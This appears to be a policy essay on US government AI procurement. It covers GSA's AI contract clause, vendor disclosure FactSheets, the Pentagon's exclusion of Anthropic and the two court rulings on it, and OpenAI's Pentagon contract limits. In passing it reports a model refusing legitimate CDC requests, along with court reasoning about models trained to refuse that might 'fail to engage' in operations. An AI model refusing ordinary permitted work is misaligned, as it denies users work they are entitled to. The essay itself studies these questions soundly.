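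The firm does not have to sign a general certificate of compliance. GSA's rules forbid the agency to require certifications from contractors unless a procurement statute allows them (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The March draft would have had vendors certify that they had deleted government data when a contract ended, but the final clause has them document the deletion instead. By accepting the contract, the firm still promises to meet every term. If it knowingly breaches an important term and keeps sending invoices, it may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

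The firm controls some of what it promises. It can let the agency export its data in an open format, log the steps that its own software takes, and instruct the model to express uncertainty. It can also report a material violation within 72 hours of learning about it.

Other promises depend on the developer:

- **Where the data goes.** Vendors generally have to keep government data on agreed premises or on services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud products, MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. The developer's ordinary API may not qualify, and its usual terms may let it keep customers' requests for a time to look for abuse.
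- **Changes to the model.** The firm must give 30 days' notice before replacing the LLM. If the developer retires it, the firm has five business days from the developer's announcement to tell the agency. It also has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. A small firm can meet the first two deadlines if the developer gives fair warning, but it may never notice the last kind of change.
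- **Foreign requirements.** After due diligence, the firm has to disclose whether anyone has modified the LLM to comply with a foreign government's requirements. Only the developer is likely to know whether it adjusted the model for the EU's AI Act, for example.

The firm can therefore make these promises safely only if the developer makes matching ones to it. The clause requires the firm to use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers, though it can rely on their attestations and existing security documents. But Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that vendors remain responsible even when they do not control the underlying model. A customer of this size cannot realistically make a frontier developer rewrite its standard terms.

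The best solution is probably to use a version of the model that the developer already sells to governments. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports that Claude for Government, which has a FedRAMP authorisation, became generally available on 30 September. The firm would still need to check that the developer's terms cover the notices it owes the agency.

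An agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would let it control versions, storage and deletion. It would then have to deal with the model's origins. Under the clause, vendors need not pass foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights. This exception does not cover models whose makers publish only the weights.

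GSA has capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order if the agency terminates the contract for cause. The March draft had no cap. On a $200,000 order, the ten-person firm would owe at most $50,000, which is still a large sum for a business that size. Larger vendors can absorb the cost and negotiate with developers, so the clause may push agencies towards buying from them or directly from the developers.

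### Questions from states and cities

In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to produce purchasing guidelines for generative AI. Under the resulting procedures, bidders must declare any generative AI in their offers and fill in a fact sheet about it, and the department assesses the risk before signing. GSA's March draft allowed vendors to disclose their AI systems after winning the contract, when it is harder for the agency to choose an alternative.

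Newsom's second order, in March 2026, moved closer to setting standards. He asked officials to recommend certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also provides for the state to make its own assessment when the federal government designates a company a supply-chain risk, so a developer excluded at the federal level could still sell to California.

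Few cities have the staff to design such a process alone. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments formed in 2023, gives them shared tools, including an AI FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The questions include what a system does, what data it uses and how the vendor has tested it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet.

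Kuehnert and colleagues studied whether the answers help. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total, and spent months observing the coalition from the inside. Two team members with expertise in AI evaluation also reviewed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, because procurement staff may lack the technical knowledge to judge a vendor's claims.

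The completed FactSheets often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that officials needed to make a decision. Officials wanted to use them to check products and assess risks, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a formality. Vendors also worried about legal exposure, competitors and how readers would interpret their answers. Some completed FactSheets are public, so a vendor that admits a weakness to one city may also reveal it to rivals. Vendors risk little by being vague, because the coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete.

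Officials could still use a FactSheet to begin a conversation with a vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the documents helped officials and vendors understand each other early on, and recommend following up with demonstrations, tests or outside evaluations. A city that reads "we test regularly for bias" can ask to see the last test, but it should not treat the sentence as evidence that the system is unbiased.

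The study's findings may apply less to frontier developers. All nine vendor interviewees came from organisations with no more than 200 people, and many small firms have never had to document a model in detail. Large developers have more expertise and usually publish model cards already, but they also have reasons not to disclose weaknesses. M-26-04 relies on the same kind of self-reporting, so federal buyers should expect some of the same problems.

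### Whether the terms reach other customers

A common argument for governing AI through purchasing is that the benefits spread to other customers. If a company would rather maintain one product than two, a condition in a government contract can change what it sells to everyone. There is good evidence of such effects in construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities also adopted the standard more often, and local suppliers invested in the necessary expertise.

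Contract terms for AI can spread easily from one government to another. State and local bodies can buy leading models at GSA's negotiated prices, and Tillipman expected other agencies to use the GSA clause as a template. The FactSheet spread among cities in the same way. But this doesn't show that banks or hospitals get safer products.

Private customers might benefit if vendors found it simpler to give everyone the same protection. A developer that must warn agencies about weaker safeguards, for instance, could easily send the same warning to all its customers. But most of the GSA clause concerns government data, and a developer can comply by keeping that data in a separate system, which Tillipman notes that terms unique to government may require. A developer could also meet the neutrality order by giving its government version different filters or standing instructions, without changing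 the public version. Software is much easier to divide this way than the skills of a local building trade.

The government also seems to have less bargaining power than its size suggests. The Vanguard USA reports that federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until the end of October 2026, while Google offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency. Developers that charge so little presumably want users and later contracts, so they do care about access, but at those prices an agency could not threaten to withhold much revenue. That may change as GSA moves to charging for actual use, with a 40% discount for Claude.

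After vendors objected to GSA's draft terms, the agency narrowed the licence, dropped the ban on foreign AI and cut most of the neutrality language. These changes may well have been improvements, but a buyer that has to give up terms to keep its suppliers is unlikely to dictate how they treat everyone else.

### Expertise, procedure and politics

Contract terms protect an agency only if someone can tell when a vendor has broken them, and many public bodies have little AI expertise. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study of records requests to 42 agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they used. The GSA clause has a similar weakness. Tillipman observed that under the June text, a vendor would decide inside its own systems which records counted as government data, without having to record how it decided. The agency may not know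 about these decisions, so it is unlikely to challenge them.

Standard terms partly answer this objection. A contracting officer who has never bought an LLM is more likely to get decent data protection from a ready-made clause than from negotiating with a developer's lawyers. GSA has also reserved the right to run automated tests on vendors' models, which one expert team could do for many agencies. Both arguments hold only if agencies prepare their staff. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, hoped that enough groundwork had gone into this but questioned why the timetable had accelerated.

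The speed also raises a procedural objection, because agencies normally have to publish significant purchasing rules for comment before they take effect. GSA released the March draft through its process for updating the Schedule, and Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the window for feedback very short. The June version appeared in the Federal Register with almost seven weeks for comments. In that notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it was gathering views before a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both. It then put the final wording into use without another round of comments.

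Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that GSA should have completed the proper process first. Tillipman disagreed, saying the government had gone too long without adequate protections and industry had been given a fair chance to respond. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the clause substantially in response, which supports her point about consultation. But consultation doesn't make the result stable, and Tillipman herself argues that contracts lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of statutes. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes. In his memorandum on the deviations, Koses encourages readers to use AI tools to compare the old and new rules.

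The political objection is that an administration can use its purchasing to reward models whose answers it likes. The neutrality order raises this concern because its example of dogma is one side's ideas. GSA has cut the list of unbiased AI principles from its clause, but vendors must still supply documents about those principles on request, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Anex-Ries thought the new wording on accuracy and objectivity still left some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

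Defenders can reply that any buyer may decide what it needs, and that an agency has good reason to want accurate answers without political advocacy. Government purchasing has also long served social aims. California's planned certifications on bias and civil rights reflect a different administration's preferences. The federal government has used contracts to influence vendors' conduct as well as their products. For example, GSA (2026) used class deviations to carry out a March 2026 order against doing business with contractors that engage in "racially discriminatory" diversity practices.

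That reply justifies setting preferences but not leaving them vague. If a contract requires a vendor to delete data within a certain time, the vendor can estimate the cost and a court can decide whether it complied. Under a ban on "ideological content", the vendor can do little but guess what the officials in charge will dislike, and a different administration could apply the same words to the opposite opinions.

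## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

After vendors objected, the General Services Administration stopped asking them for a licence covering every lawful use. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic and did not drop it. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump banned its products across the federal government, and the Pentagon formally excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

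### From the agreement to the ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputed this history, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

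Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

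On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy by instructing officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to a rule for the whole industry.

The dispute also became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

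Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy later gave the court an account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

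Officials never invoked the Act, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to remove use restrictions. The threat to invoke it later damaged the government's case, because Lin thought it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated the company as a danger to it. The two positions may be easier to reconcile than she allowed, since a buyer that depends on a single supplier has good reason to worry about what that supplier might do. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But the usual solution is to find a second supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without designating Anthropic a risk.

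### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions go ahead. Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and the president and his commanders choose missions within those limits. Voters can remove a president but not a vendor's chief executive. If every vendor added its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to plan around several companies' policies, which might change with each company's leadership.

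As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. On that account, an officer facing an incoming attack might have to phone an executive before using the software. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's own example concerned an offer to relax that policy, although an exception that requires a phone call is of little use in an emergency.

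The government also cited two incidents as reasons for distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Both incidents were modest, but the first shows that a model can refuse a legitimate government task because of how its developer built it.

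Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, it argued, Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. In January Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. For example, officials can often lawfully buy commercial data on people's movements and purchases. No agency has enough analysts to profile every citizen from such data, but a model might do it cheaply. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

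The Pentagon's argument is stronger against the surveillance restriction than against the one on weapons. A developer knows a great deal about whether its model is reliable enough to control a weapon. But how much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question that legislators have a better claim to answer, although Anthropic complained that they had not yet done so. Neither side's argument means that Anthropic had to sell or the Pentagon had to buy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose one. The courts had to decide what else the government could do to a company that refused its terms.

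### The ban and the two designations

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition.

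A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with one military contract from renting servers to Anthropic. Following the president's order, the General Services Administration suspended access to Claude on its AI platform that day, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

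The formal justification came after Hegseth's announcement. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two statutes the next day. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination under the second statute until 19 March, ten days after it sued. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and also applied the ban to contractors.

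Negotiations continued even so. On the morning of 4 March, the day the notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10 for one designation and section 4713 of Title 41 for the other. The two statutes differ in who can pose the risk and in other ways.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
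|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether bad intent is needed | Yes, on Lin's reading, which limits the law to covert acts or hacks | No, according to the majority of the appeals court |
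| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if he acts before hearing from the supplier |
| What process the supplier gets | None in advance under the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and a chance to respond, which the secretary can postpone in an urgent case |
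| What he can bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | The supplier's information technology in the department's purchases, including through subcontractors |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became section 3252, out of concern that the global trade in information technology left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress did not require officials to warn the supplier first, presumably because foreign enemies generally have no right to a hearing. It required other checks instead, including a notice to congressional committees explaining why less intrusive measures would not work.

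Section 3252 also restricts court review when officials limit what they disclose about a decision. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, argued that Anthropic had several independent ways around this restriction. The restriction ultimately mattered little because the government publicly filed the whole record of the section 3252 decision.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a supplier excluded under section 4713 petitions the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit directly. In Lin's court in San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's directive and Hegseth's order to contractors.

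### Judge Lin's rulings in San Francisco

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked the measures while the case continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). She delayed the order for seven days to give the government time to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February but still allowed the Pentagon to switch lawfully to other suppliers.

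On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She first considered whether the technical danger existed. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it hands over a fixed copy of the model, which it then cannot see, alter or switch off. To change the model, it has to supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

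The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology vendors could try to corrupt an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms. She held that an open disagreement over a contract is not the kind of covert sabotage that section 3252 covers.

She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

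For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memorandum, where he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The posts by Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and supposed arrogance.

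She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Officials should have told the company what they suspected and let it reply before damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work. An earlier exchange might have corrected Michael's mistake about Anthropic's access to Claude, and the government had not shown that the matter was too urgent to wait.

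Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled against the company on some claims involving agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. The government asked her to return the designation to the Pentagon for reconsideration while leaving it in force. She decided that the errors were too serious for that, and that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, whose terms she left to a separate order. She refused to delay the injunction by another seven days.

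### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

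At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

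The majority's main step was to interpret the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must also refer to hostile conduct. Katsas gave it a neutral meaning, holding that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model's design and operation, whatever the developer's motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) summarises the test as what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

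The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute about the overseas operation. He reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

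Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that prompt notice of the exclusion and an opportunity to contest it afterwards satisfied due process. It rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for advocating a policy on AI.

Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

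### Why the courts disagreed

The rulings disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a possible "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether "any person" might "manipulate" a product. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse a task could fit the second description but not the first, so both rulings could be right on this point.

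The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the restrictions in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce them through training. The judges may have had different stages in mind. Anthropic cannot interfere with a copy that the Pentagon is already using, but it decides how to train the next model, which affects what that model will refuse.

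Testing should reveal many such refusals before the Pentagon deploys a new version, but could miss rare ones. That possibility is the best technical argument for the majority's position, but it also applies to every other leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

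The disagreement over retaliation is harder to explain by the wording of the laws, because the First Amendment applies equally to both designations and Hegseth made both determinations on the same day. Anthropic had rejected the contract term and publicly criticised the Pentagon at about the same time, so each court had to decide whether the rejection or the criticism had led to the exclusion.

Good evidence supports the majority's answer. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the government acted only after the company refused the term. The D.C. Circuit's judges had already called this refusal the impetus for the government's decision when they declined to suspend the designation in April (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

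Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon treating them as a security risk. Officials first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press. She also pointed to a government filing stating that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If officials believed this, accepting the contract term would not have prevented the exclusion, so Anthropic's refusal cannot fully explain it.

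Lin was also judging a wider set of actions than the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A customer that dislikes a contract term has an ordinary reason to stop buying the product, but much less reason to ban the supplier from agencies with no role in defence or to forbid contractors from having any dealings with it. These broader measures made punishment a more convincing explanation in Lin's San Francisco case, whereas the contract dispute was a more plausible reason for the supply-chain exclusion alone.

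The courts also deferred to the government to different degrees. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon's finding was reasonable and treated gaps in the process as harmless because earlier consultation would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin would not assume that. She accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but held that officials still need some concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

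### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists its four arguments:

- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".
- Hegseth bypassed the notice and the chance to respond that the statute gives suppliers.
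- The ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process.
- The majority ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

The third argument gains some support from *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 18 August. The court held that the Pentagon should have given the technology company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company", because officials had not shown a specific need for urgency. Lin relied on the decision nine days later. It would be odd if an American supplier had a weaker right to a hearing than a company accused of working for the Chinese military. The government can answer that section 4713 expressly allows officials to act first in urgent cases, and that Hegseth found this case urgent. The full court would then have to decide how closely judges should examine such a finding.

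*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's definition of "manipulate", which could apply to any developer that trains a model.

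Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely because the full D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

### What the exclusion bars

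After the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The president's ban on other agencies using Claude and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic are both blocked, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

Contractors may still use Claude for other customers. For example, an engineering firm could use Claude to write software for a hospital, but would have to use another model for a Pentagon maintenance system. The chief information officer's order, as National Law Review describes it, prohibits contractors from using Anthropic's products in any of their Pentagon work. A firm might easily misjudge this rule if it relied on what the Justice Department told Lin's court in March. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the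 department said a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write code for a Pentagon national security system, but that statement concerned only section 3252.

Parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic despite these rules. The company briefed officials from several agencies on its Mythos model, and according to news reports that Lin cited in her ruling, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying it in April. Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic's existing contracts were cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but the government later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

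The measures affected Anthropic's other business before any court had ruled. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to the company's strong growth in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then.

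### What other contractors can expect

A vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms in a negotiation ordinarily risks losing the sale. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it could also be excluded from other contractors' work for the department. The secretary must still find a significant risk and conclude that no milder measure would be enough, and a court can review those findings. But the ruling suggests that judges will accept them fairly readily when military operations are at stake.

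The risk is greatest for developers, since they can hardly avoid shaping what their models refuse. A developer might train a model not to help anyone make a nerve agent, and the model might then refuse a Pentagon scientist working on an antidote. On the majority's reading, that training counts as manipulation. Officials would probably ask for a less restricted version before considering an exclusion, since the CDC's problem was solved without excluding anyone. But the developer would still be negotiating with a customer that could resort to exclusion, an unusually severe alternative.

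Lin's ruling protects a company that the government punishes for its public statements, but a vendor cannot easily predict whether a court will see its case that way. In April a source in the contracting industry told the news site Nextgov/FCW that firms feared losing work over their "past corporate decisions or public stances", Washington Technology reports. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and had little guidance on what to do about products already built with Claude. After her August ruling, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the decision removed uncertainty for businesses. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation four weeks later.

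Michael has said that the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single model. Using several suppliers would make its systems more resilient and reduce the need for emergency powers if one supplier refused a contract term. It would also leave the next developer that objects to a use of its model with less bargaining power than Anthropic had. On the day Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

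## The limits written into OpenAI's Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced on 28 February, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that its Pentagon deal rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had refused to give up the first two limits. But OpenAI also let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic would not do. How far the limits restrict that permission depends on their wording.

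The full contract is not public. OpenAI published two paragraphs of it in February and two more sentences in March. In September a news site used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers from four developers, but many pages were heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February whose "System Oversight" section the government had blacked out completely. Any reading of the published clauses is provisional, because a term elsewhere in the contract could change their effect.

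### The February text

The opening clause allows use for all lawful purposes, as long as the use fits the law, the military's operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The first two conditions add little, because a lawful purpose already fits the law and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The third might help OpenAI if the protocols include the company's own safety rules, but the published text does not specify whose protocols count.

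The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit therefore depends on a rule outside the contract that requires human control, and there may not be one. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, told Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser standard than control, since a commander who sends drones into an area to attack any tank they find has exercised judgment even if nobody approves each target.

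The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve does not direct a weapon independently. That use is closer to how the military already uses such models. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. The limit on high-stakes decisions is also conditional, since it covers only decisions that already require human approval under the same laws and policies.

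When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, the contract requires it to follow two intelligence statutes, a presidential order on intelligence, its own directives and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It already had to obey all of these. The clause on domestic law enforcement likewise adds no limits beyond those in the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws.

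One sentence, which forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", looks more like a new ban. But Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that almost any constraint on monitoring would arguably take it outside the ban, and that "as consistent with these authorities" ties the ban to the existing laws.

### When a limit only repeats the law

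A contract can prohibit a use regardless of whether the law allows it. If the Pentagon had promised never to let the model select a human target without an officer's approval, that promise would hold even if every law allowed the use. Most of the February text instead repeats current law, so it doesn't prevent legal uses that OpenAI finds objectionable. Such clauses can still be useful, because OpenAI could claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon used its model illegally, whereas it might have no standing to sue over the illegal act itself.

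Limits that depend on policy can also disappear when the policy changes. Hegseth could rewrite Directive 3000.09 without congressional approval, and in July Warren asked him whether he planned to. If a new directive dropped the requirement for human involvement for some class of weapon, a contract limit that applied only where "Department policy requires human control" would no longer cover that class.

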